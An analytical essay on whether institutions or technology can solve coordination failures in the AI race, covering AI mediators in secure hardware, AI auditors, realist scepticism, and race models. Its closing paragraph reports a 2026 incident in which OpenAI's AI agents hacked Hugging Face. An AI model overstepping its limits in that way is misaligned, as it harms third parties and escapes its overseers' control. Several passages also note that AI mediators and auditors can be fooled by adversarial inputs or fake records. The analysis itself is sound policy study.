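A retired judge could carry sealed answers between two laboratories today, but supporters of an AI mediator think it would be better because engineers could make it delete what it learned. In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, some of whom work at cryptocurrency firms, give the example of John Harrison, the eighteenth-century clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. He had to show officials his design before they paid him, and then waited decades for the money. In the paper's scheme, an AI agent for the buyer examines the invention inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that hides a running program even from the computer's owner. If the buyer's and seller's agents agree, the hardware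 releases the design and the payment together, and otherwise it deletes everything.

Such hardware is not perfectly secure, so they also calculate how valuable a secret it could protect. The parties divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If *p* is the chance of detecting any one of them and *C* is the penalty each would pay, then by their formula a secret is safe up to a value of *kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)/(1 − *p*)ᵏ. When the chance of detection is one half, this limit is *C* if one provider could steal the secret alone and 21*C* if three would have to collude.

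Dividing the secret therefore helps a lot, but the formula depends on a penalty that somebody must be able to impose. A secret that decided who led the world in AI might also be worth more than 21 times the most a hardware company could pay.

The model inside the hardware has to be trustworthy too. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind propose using a capable model as a trusted third party. The model must keep no memory of what it reads, send information only where the parties have agreed, and be good enough at the task. The parties must also be able to check that the right model is running with the right instructions. They say all of these conditions are only partly achievable at present. There is no standard for who should run the system, and they suggest, among other options, a neutral host that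 everyone trusts.

Two rival laboratories would find it hard to agree on a model to mediate, because one of them might well have made the most capable one. An open model, whose inner workings anybody can download, would be easier to check, but Shumailov and colleagues note that opponents could use their own copies to find inputs that fool it. Each laboratory could spend weeks practising on the mediator before the negotiation. The two-laboratory sketch suggests asking several different models and acting only when they all agree, but the parties would still have to agree on which models to ask.

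A trusted AI mediator is still possible despite these problems. People have always had to decide which mediators to trust, and they may one day be able to check a machine more thoroughly than a person. But Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not currently exist.

### Making the deal hold

After the mediator announces a deal, each laboratory still has to stop training. In a stag hunt, the announcement may be enough, provided the answers were honest. In a prisoner's dilemma, both laboratories would answer yes, since the answer doesn't bind them, and then carry on training. A laboratory could also answer yes just to find out whether its rival was willing to stop.

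Forethought proposes confidential monitoring for this problem. Suppose laboratory B wants to know whether laboratory A has started a large training run since the pause began. The laboratories jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the question. The auditor reads all of A's records, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and writes a report for both sides that answers the question and rates how good its access was. The operators then delete A's data. B gets the answer without seeing A's research, so A loses one of its best reasons for refusing inspection.

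The auditor can judge only what it is shown, and a laboratory that wanted to cheat might build a convincing set of fake records. Forethought considers this technology difficult to build, and one of the first projects it suggests is a system that tries to detect whether its surroundings are real or fake. Inspecting the chips and buildings themselves would make faking harder.

Breaches that are detected also need a penalty. Another of Forethought's sketches describes automated arbitrators that settle disputes cheaply and pay out deposits on their own. Each laboratory could put up a few billion dollars and lose it if the auditor found a breach. Even the largest deposit it could afford may not deter a laboratory that expects a decisive lead. Courts would also need to recognise such contracts, unless the contracts were self-enforcing.

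*Using AI and cryptography to make cooperation rational* describes a more radical solution, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of "programme equilibrium". Each player in a prisoner's dilemma hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other player's program. Suppose both submit a program that waits if the other program is identical to it and rushes if not. Both then wait and, with the payoffs in the earlier table, get 3 each. If one player changes even a single line to gain an advantage, the programs differ, so its rival rushes and it gets at most 2. Neither player therefore gains by changing its program, even if they play only once and there is no court.

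This answers the commitment problem, but it works because the programs make the decisions, and a company's managers can overrule its software. To use the idea, each laboratory would have to give a program irrevocable control of its data centres and prove to its rival that it had done so. The two would also have to agree on who installs the controls, and neither could keep other data centres outside them.

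### Secrecy for cartels and plotters

The tools that help two laboratories agree on a pause would also help them agree to raise prices. A sealed mediator would let members of a cartel find out who was willing to join without leaving any evidence. Forethought lists collusion between AI companies against the rest of society among the dangers, along with coup plots. Someone planning a coup has the same problem as a laboratory that wants to pause, because asking the wrong person is dangerous.

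Giving a regulator access to the mediator's records would make this kind of abuse harder. But the parties were honest only because nobody else could read their answers, and a laboratory might not trust the regulator to keep those answers secret.

Forethought replies that the benefits are very large, that someone will probably build these tools anyway, and that careful early projects can favour the safer versions. Transparent aids to group discussion, for example, seem hard to misuse. Forethought also says it is not yet confident which versions are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else. Its case for working on the tools early is reasonable, but the versions that look safest are open, and the two laboratories need a confidential one.

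### If the negotiators were far more intelligent

Some people hope for a much larger change than a few new tools. *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?*, a short post that its author calls a musing, suggests that AI systems might make people far better at working together by collecting what everyone knows and sending it to whoever needs it. This might happen before an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system rapidly makes itself more capable. In the post's example, a software company uses AI to record how programmers fix bugs and to advise the next programmer who meets the same bug.

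That would be useful, but the programmers share an employer and have little reason to hide a fix from each other. The example is therefore weak evidence about rival laboratories, which do have reasons to hide things. One commenter on the post doubted that AI would help in time, because people have worked hard on coordination for a very long time and it may be the last problem they solve.

The boldest claim is that aligned and very capable AI would solve the problem. People who hold this view expect the struggle over institutions, which Casper describes as never-ending, to last a few decades at most. By then, they expect people to have handed most decisions to AI systems or to greatly enhanced humans. These successors would overcome most of today's institutional difficulties by being smarter and more competent, and they could do it honestly, without a small group seizing power.

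Programme equilibrium gives this claim some support. An AI system might be able to show another system its code as proof that it will keep a promise, while people have no equivalent way to prove this. If engineers learned to read a model's intentions reliably, AI negotiators could make commitments that no human government has been able to make.

The main reply, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to reach a bargain. Suppose two AI systems must divide a gain of 100. One insists on equal shares and refuses anything below 50. The other insists on shares that reflect what each side contributed, and offers 40. Refusing that offer can be sensible, because a negotiator known for accepting bad offers will get more of them. Greater intelligence wouldn't settle which standard of fairness to use. The systems could negotiate over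 the standard, but each standard favours one of them, so they would face the same problem again.

Human negotiators differ in this way too. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research in which the average offer was usually between 42 and 48 percent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. Separately trained AI systems might similarly learn different ideas of a fair offer, or different beliefs about when a threat is a bluff.

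This argument shows that intelligence does not guarantee agreement, but not that very capable systems would often fail to agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that many of them might work out a rule both sides can accept. If they failed one time in a thousand where people fail one time in ten, the bold claim would be mostly right.

Timing is a bigger difficulty for this argument. Developers are racing to build the same systems that are supposed to solve the problem. If the race leads someone to release a dangerous model, the aligned negotiators may never exist. If one developer wins outright, it may have nobody left to bargain with. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that developers may have fixed their systems' bargaining habits by the time such systems exist, perhaps by accident. It thinks today's developers are better placed to agree, partly because they can't yet tell which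 arrangement would favour them.

Weaker AI could arrive in time, and Forethought is relying on this. It thinks AI systems can already help groups discuss decisions and may soon outperform human negotiators when little is at stake. It expects diplomats to adopt these tools later than businesses do. Businesses might therefore have excellent AI mediators for years before the US and Chinese governments would consider using one.

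### Whether a trusted mediator is an institution

The last reply is that a mediator accepted by everyone is an institution, at least if the laboratories use it regularly. It performs some of the functions that Keohane attributed to international institutions. Forethought's arbitrators would be audited, and their decisions could be appealed to human judges. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their system replaces one trusted third party with another, though they argue that the new one requires a weaker kind of trust.

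This reply succeeds partly by definition. If every device that changes what rivals know counts as an institution once they agree to use it, then only institutions can solve coordination failures. Someone who favours technology can accept the label and still argue that the invention made the institution possible, because the two laboratories had the same laws and interests before the mediator arrived as afterwards, but had no deal.

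The two sides still disagree about how much a machine mediator can do without outside enforcement. The answer depends on which of Fearon's obstacles matters most in AI. If developers would keep to a pause but are afraid to suggest one, a good mediator might be nearly all they need. Fearon thought that two states in a pure stag hunt should be able to solve it just by talking. If each developer would break the pause to gain a decisive lead, a mediator can only tell them that they would both prefer joint restraint, which they already know. They would need a penalty large enough to outweigh the lead, or controls that neither could remove. A government might impose these on companies, but states would have to accept them voluntarily.

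## The argument that rival states will not accept binding limits

Realism, a school of thought in international relations, starts from anarchy, meaning the absence of a world government. A state that is attacked or cheated has no police to call, so it relies on its own strength and on allies whose interests may change. Even states that only want to be safe can threaten each other because, as Jervis (1978) described in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less secure. A country may buy missiles only for protection, but its neighbour still has to plan for the possibility that they will be used to attack. In an essay on arms control, Jervis noted that if anarchy causes war, nobody can rule war out without creating a world government.

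Realists expect little from international institutions. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises the sceptical view without endorsing it. On this view, agreements reflect what powerful states already want to do or serve some secondary diplomatic purpose, and a state is reliably safe only if it has an advantage over its rivals or a very good defence. A great power may therefore keep a treaty for decades while the terms suit it, and leave when they no longer do. The United States agreed in a 1972 treaty not to build a nationwide missile defence, and withdrew from it in 2002.

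Chatham House gives two reasons why the United States and China are deadlocked over AI. The United States can regulate its own AI companies whenever it chooses, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China can't accept inspections that would show outsiders its developers' training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The two governments discuss AI, but these talks don't commit either of them to limits. Chatham House thinks that lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than coordinating.

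### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control had never worked and never could, because its supporters ignored politics. States want limits on each other's weapons when they are hostile, but that hostility also stops them from agreeing. Friendly states could agree easily but don't need to. Bauer sums up this "arms control paradox" by calling arms control "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible".

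Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies the paradox to the present. The United States neither wants nor needs arms treaties with Britain or France. It might want treaties with Russia and China, but he thinks both are building up their forces to displace the United States, so they won't bargain those forces away. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, favours talking to them but opposes negotiating, partly because Washington tends to delay its own weapons programmes while negotiations last.

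In August 2026 the same think tank, the National Institute for Public Policy, published a longer restatement, *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026). Dodge adds that treaties hurt democracies more than dictatorships because democracies comply with them. She also thinks that elected leaders are slow to admit a rival is cheating, since they would have to tell voters that a treaty they had celebrated was failing. Her recommendations are milder than Gray's slogan and assume that arms control can sometimes work. She wants every American negotiating team to have critics assigned to challenge its assumptions, and she wants the government to spell out the consequences of violations in advance.

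Trachtenberg and Dodge both rely heavily on the 1972 treaty. American officials expected that if neither side defended its cities against missiles, the Soviet Union would have less reason to build more missiles. Instead, the Soviet Union enormously expanded its missile forces. This is good evidence that the officials misjudged Soviet aims, but it doesn't show what the Soviet Union would have built if it had faced American defences.

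The historical record is less one-sided than Gray claimed. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them slightly more common than wars between states. Her count includes conditions that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and deals between states on fairly good terms, so the number alone doesn't refute his claim. The treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles is stronger evidence against it. That September, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Soviet officials had reason to doubt Reagan too.

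Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat won't bother with a treaty. If political upheaval in the rival country lowers that to 50 percent, a treaty with intrusive inspections becomes worth trying. Gray's supporters can reply that relations were already improving by 1987, and Trachtenberg points out that Moscow later violated the treaty. But if Gray's supporters take every successful agreement as proof that relations were already good, no case could count against the paradox. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* suggests that restraint helps improve relations, which in turn makes more restraint possible.

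AI also differs from missiles in that even close allies might need an agreement about it, which weakens half of the paradox. British missiles don't worry the United States because Britain has no wish to attack it, but a British AI model that escaped its developers' control could do harm whatever Britain wished. Allies could probably reach an agreement about such models. The other half of the paradox still applies to the United States and China, whose hostility could block a deal that both need.

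### Why a promise may not bind the winner

Besides hostility, a commitment problem can keep rival states from accepting limits. Fearon pointed out that a rising state can't credibly promise to hold back once it is stronger, and Powell later worked out in *War as a Commitment Problem* how large the change in power has to be to cause a war.

Suppose states A and B share something worth 100 a year. A war would give the winner all of it permanently but destroy a fifth of its value. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 a year from fighting. Next year, A's chance will rise to 90 percent. A could then expect 72 a year from a war and won't settle for less, which leaves B with 28 at most. B therefore does better by attacking now. Even if A gave B the whole 100 this year in return for peace, the extra 60 would make up for only five later years of getting 28 instead of 40.

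Both states would prefer a permanent 55–45 split to fighting today, and A would promise one. B can't rely on the promise, because next year A will be able to get 72 by threatening war. If A's chance of winning rose only to 70 percent, A could demand 56, and B would keep 44 and have no reason to attack.

Powell argues that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, they save 20. A's expected payoff from war grows by 32, more than the savings, if its chance of winning rises to 90 percent, but by only 16 if it rises to 70 percent. The speed of the shift also matters, because a state that grows slowly has many years in which to compensate its rival.

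AI could produce an extreme version of the problem Powell described, although he wasn't writing about AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Many people expect AGI to give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate everyone else. A state with that advantage could ignore any promise it had made before gaining it. Its rivals know this beforehand, which gives them a reason to attack while they still can.

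A confidential mediator of the kind Forethought proposes wouldn't help, because the two sides aren't hiding anything that would change the outcome. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. British leaders were unsure for years what Hitler wanted. As they became surer, war became more likely, because they learned that he wanted more than they would concede. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of "accommodating him".

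Concessions can also strengthen a rival in later negotiations. When Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, they left Germany in a stronger position to make its next demand. A country that leads in AI might similarly fear that a rival would use a pause to catch up and then insist on better terms.

An agreement could in principle avoid Powell's problem by stopping either side from getting far ahead, since the shift in power would never happen and nobody would have to trust a future winner. The danger would then be breakout, where one side secretly or suddenly abandons the agreement to gain a lead before others can respond. If a few months' head start could be decisive, the agreement would need to detect cheating within weeks, but if a lead takes years to become decisive, the other side has time to notice and catch up.

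### Keeping the lead and setting terms later

One policy that people draw from this is to win first and negotiate afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose it, identify four premises behind it:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Controlling AGI while rivals don't gives a state a decisive advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing or probably will.

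A government that accepts all four has reason to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow its rivals'. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival would be at stake, and the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan.

The main objection is that a country could win the race and then lose control of what it had built. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, so they know less about how to control the decisive one. Alignment research also wouldn't remove the danger of a preventive war.

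Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a lead would be decisive. A small lead may not be enough, and a large one is hard to keep when rivals can steal models. They report that AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, and that only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a capable state.

They revise the payoffs in stages. The table shows state A's payoff at each stage, and only the order of the numbers within each row matters.

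| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a stag hunt. The last step matters most. In the third row, A still loses nothing by racing if B holds back, and gains by racing if B races, so a cautious government would race. The rise from 3 to 5 reflects the idea that states can use the time they gain to reduce the risks together, which someone who expects the other side to cheat has no reason to accept.

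Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that racing could persuade a hesitant one to start. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, since governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. Chatham House, by contrast, describes the United States and China as already in a race for supremacy.

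Powell's argument also raises a problem for the plan to set terms later. The leader can't dictate terms while its rivals have real bargaining power, and if its lead is growing large enough to remove that power, they have a strong reason to steal or sabotage the technology first. Promising them generous terms doesn't help, for the same reason that A's promise of a 55–45 split didn't.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

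In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using that incentive to sabotage as a deterrent. They call their plan "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under this plan, a state wouldn't try to build superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, rivals could start with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort.

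MAIM needs no treaty or trust, so it fits realist assumptions well. But it requires states to believe that a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival, either because the rival would use it against them or because the rival would lose control of it. They must also be able to find and damage the rival's project at less cost and risk than joining a race. And each state must believe that the others would carry out such an attack.

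Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objection is the risk of escalation. Developers will probably protect important projects much better than they do now, perhaps with AI systems that find and fix security flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, governments will have only missiles left. A government might then bomb a rival's data centre because it wrongly believed that the rival, which might have nuclear weapons, was training a forbidden model there.

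They also expect deterrence to weaken over time. Sabotage works best against large, visible targets, and better chips and algorithms should eventually let developers train dangerous models without huge data centres. They still don't reject MAIM, because a race could lead to nuclear war too and they can't tell which risk is greater. Deterrence might allow time for research and negotiation, and they think it especially worth examining if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage looked imminent.

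MAIM may also need more cooperation than it seems to. A state can avoid provoking an attack only if it knows what its rivals would attack. The states would have to agree, at least roughly, on which projects are too dangerous, and they would need some way to show that a suspicious building was harmless. These are some of the jobs Keohane thought international institutions could do.

### An institution that is too powerful

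Another reason to refuse binding limits is that the body enforcing them could be dangerous. Any body able to stop the United States and China from training a model would have more power over them than any international organisation has now. Whoever took control of it could shut down rivals' projects and protect their own. If it also ran the only permitted advanced AI project, it could gain the decisive advantage it was supposed to keep others from getting.

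A weaker institution might protect whoever was ahead when it began. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and requires its other members to do without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that licensed today's leading developers could similarly make their temporary lead permanent, and the licensed companies would have good reason to lobby for safety rules that newcomers couldn't afford.

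The best reply is that a race concentrates power too, and with fewer safeguards. People who favour racing expect the winner to be able to dominate everyone else, so they can't reject an institution just because it would be powerful. They have to show that it would be more dangerous than an unchecked winner. An institution can also restrain AI without owning any. Its founders could let it inspect and halt projects but not build models, divide control among several states, and make its powers expire unless members renew them. Its members could elect the people who run it, as Törbel's cattle owners did.

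These safeguards have drawbacks. If several states must all approve any order to halt a project, each of them can block an order against itself, but a powerful state may refuse to join if a majority can overrule it. Licences that expire would make it harder to entrench today's leaders, but someone would still have to decide who gets the next ones.

### The realist argument for cooperation

In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Charles Glaser agreed with realists that states have to look after themselves, but thought many of them were wrong to conclude that competing is always the safest way to do so. A state that starts an arms race may lose it. Even if it keeps up, its new weapons may frighten a rival that wanted only security into becoming more dangerous. An agreement that limits both sides can therefore be in a state's own interest. Glaser recognised that the other side might cheat, but thought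 a state should weigh that risk against the risks of an arms race, which realists tended to neglect.

He also wrote that the line between allies and adversaries "is not always sharp", because an ally may later become an adversary. This poses a difficulty for Gray's paradox, which depends on a clear difference between states that need arms control and states that don't.

Whether Glaser's argument applies to AI depends on conditions that Jervis described earlier. States are more likely to cooperate when they lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, and when they would all suffer badly from a failure to cooperate. If the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, being exploited is a disaster and cooperation is very hard. But if the first country is likely to lose control of its AGI, it gains little by building it first, and a selfish government has good reason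 to want a limit that also binds its rival.

John Mearsheimer, a leading realist of the more pessimistic kind, objected in *Realists as Idealists* (2011) that a later version of Glaser's theory describes what states should do rather than what they actually do. Rival governments could likewise refuse a limit on AI that is in both their interests, out of fear, bad advice or pressure at home. But the objection also changes what the pessimists can claim, because if governments refuse limits by misjudging their own interests, better evidence about the dangers of AI might change their minds.

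## Whether the AI race has the structure of a coordination failure

Two developers could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or no dilemma at all, depending on how dangerous they think AI is. In an invented example, each can race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each gets 5. A catastrophe leaves both at −20, whoever caused it.

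Let *q* be the chance of a catastrophe if one developer races, and *p* the chance if both do. If only one races, its expected payoff is 10 − 30*q* and the other's is −20*q*. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 5 − 25*p*.

| *q* | *p* | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 7 | −2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | −6 | −5 | Stag hunt |
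| 0.3 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | −6 | −7.5 | Holding back is always best |

Solving the prisoner's dilemma requires enforcement. A developer gains 3 by racing if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it will hold back only if it expects a penalty of more than 3 for racing. In the stag hunt, assurance is enough. A developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to do the same, and inspectors might give it that much confidence. With the numbers in the bottom row, racing is a mistake even against a rival that races, so the developers don't need to inspect or punish each other as long as both know how dangerous racing is.

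More generally, a developer does better to hold back against a rival that holds back when *q* is above 0.2, and against a rival that races when *p* is above 0.2 + 0.8*q*. At *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.3, the developers play a game of chicken, where each wants to race only if the other doesn't. An institution would then have to settle who gives way and what they get in return. If *p* is below 0.04, both developers prefer a race to joint restraint, so there is no coordination failure to solve.

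This is a stag hunt only if the second racer adds fairly little danger, so that a developer whose rival is already racing has less to lose by joining in. If each racer had an independent 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, two together would have a 51 percent chance, which is close to the bottom row. For the chance to be only 40 percent, their failures have to overlap, perhaps because both use the same flawed training method.

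The structure of the game depends on the values assigned to outcomes as well as their probabilities. If falling behind were worth −5 instead of 0, because the winner would dominate the loser, holding back alone in the bottom row would yield −9.5. Racing would yield −7.5, which is better, so the game would become a stag hunt again.

The developers may also disagree about the numbers. If A believes those in the top row and B those in the middle row, A will race whatever B does. B would wait if A did, but it expects A to race, so it races too. One optimistic developer is enough to start the race, and B can't get assurance that A will wait, because A doesn't intend to.

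*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that racing is the dominant choice in AI and that coordination will be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. The paper is preliminary, and its main test case is the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But a drone that malfunctions does little harm to the country that built it, so the comparison leaves out the danger to the racer, which could turn the AI race into a stag hunt.

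### A race in which caution costs speed

In the example, *p* and *q* are fixed, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) they depend on how careful the racers decide to be. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

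A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But disaster becomes more likely by *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams take less care when there are more of them or when they like each other less. If the formula gives more than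 1, they take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Skill *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
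| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in the top row because teams that learn they are nearly level have the most to gain from reducing safety. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1 and has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. The effect reverses in the bottom row, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, and teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

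The danger in the model comes from learning how far along a rival is. The teams have made no agreement, so the model doesn't cover inspections that check compliance with one. An inspector who reported only whether a laboratory had kept its promise would avoid most of the danger. The result is therefore a weaker objection than it seems to the inspection that earlier parts of the argument for institutions relied on. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend merging teams and building trust between them, and acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can make trust harder to build.

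### When luck matters too

In a race model where the highest score always wins, even a tiny lead is decisive. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and over 99 percent when it is 50.

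They also find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity and decisiveness are high. The result reverses when luck plays a larger part in who wins. In the case they plot, this happens once decisiveness (*m*) falls below about 6. Two states that know they are level then have little reason to cut corners, because a small improvement barely changes their chances of winning, and states that know they are far apart compete less. Knowing no one's capability, including one's own, is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

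They think the history of the atomic bomb supports the idea that decisiveness matters. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American officials could forecast when a bomb would be ready, and the government was spending heavily and accepting more risk. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the change without the model.

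In another version, the loser's project can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. If enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its own capability, making the loser's safety count as much as the winner's can cut the level of safety in half. This version fits AI better, because a company's model can do harm even if the company isn't in first place.

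AI companies can compare their rivals' released models with their own, so they have a fairly good idea of who is ahead. Knowing this could be dangerous if a small lead in AI is decisive. According to Lawfare, a small lead is probably not decisive in the market, because AI products have few of the network effects that make it hard for customers to leave the first successful company. A military lead could be more decisive than a commercial one, so knowing who is ahead might be dangerous between governments even if it is harmless between companies.

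### The missile gap

States can also race because they are wrong about their rivals. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would think it was too far behind to compete and give in to Soviet demands. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own instead. By 1961, when American officials learned that the estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

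The United States had been trying to catch up with a country that was behind it. Better information would have removed one reason to hurry, as Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts when the true gap is wide. But misjudgement was only part of the cause. By 1965, four years after it discovered the mistake, the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles. Accurate information can also start a race. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Americans correctly saw that they were slightly behind, sped up, and launched their own satellite four months later.

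In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suspect that the United States may be exaggerating a foreign threat again. They see little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies, which benefit if the government believes in a race. However, China could be doing more in secret.

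### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of what these race models assume. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. They think nuclear power, rather than nuclear weapons, is the right comparison for accidents with non-military AI. Countries did not race to build reactors the way they raced to build bombs. Reactor accidents hurt people nearby, and the public in many countries reacted strongly against the technology.

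If they are right, *p* may be below 0.04 in the worked example. Both developers would then do better by racing, and an agreement to hold back would only deprive people of useful products. Competition can also spread the benefits by keeping prices down and preventing one company from controlling the technology.

Competition can also improve safety, because when customers and regulators punish a careless company, rivals with better safety records benefit. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless-car company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the next year.

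Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, also set out the case that moving quickly helps safety research. Findings about weak models may not apply to stronger ones, so researchers need stronger models to study. More capable models could also do some of the research themselves. They reply that legislation and political agreements take time, and that better models can't speed them up very much. Testing a model for dangerous abilities also helps little if competition prevents its developer from stopping when the model fails the test.

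The comparison with nuclear power works best when the people harmed can make the developer stop and when survivors can learn from the accident. A catastrophe that crossed borders might meet neither condition. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's other claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve, and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it.

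Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and don't try to quantify probabilities. But the median isn't enough to show that there is no coordination failure. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that Narayanan and Kapoor are right and *p* is zero, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that *p* is 0.5. The average *p* is then 0.05, so joint restraint is still slightly better than a race. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restraint has its own risks, and that governments should instead reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

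### If racing is the main danger

Rendall and colleagues think a race would be dangerous even for the country most likely to win it, which might still lose, provoke a nuclear war, or build a superintelligence that nobody could control. They worry more about losing control than about war. A race would reward developers who skipped alignment research, while governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed rival over computer research.

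Some people who argue that AI systems already break rules meant to constrain them cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that existing controls may not be enough. It is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, since OpenAI was able to stop the agents and investigate what they had done.

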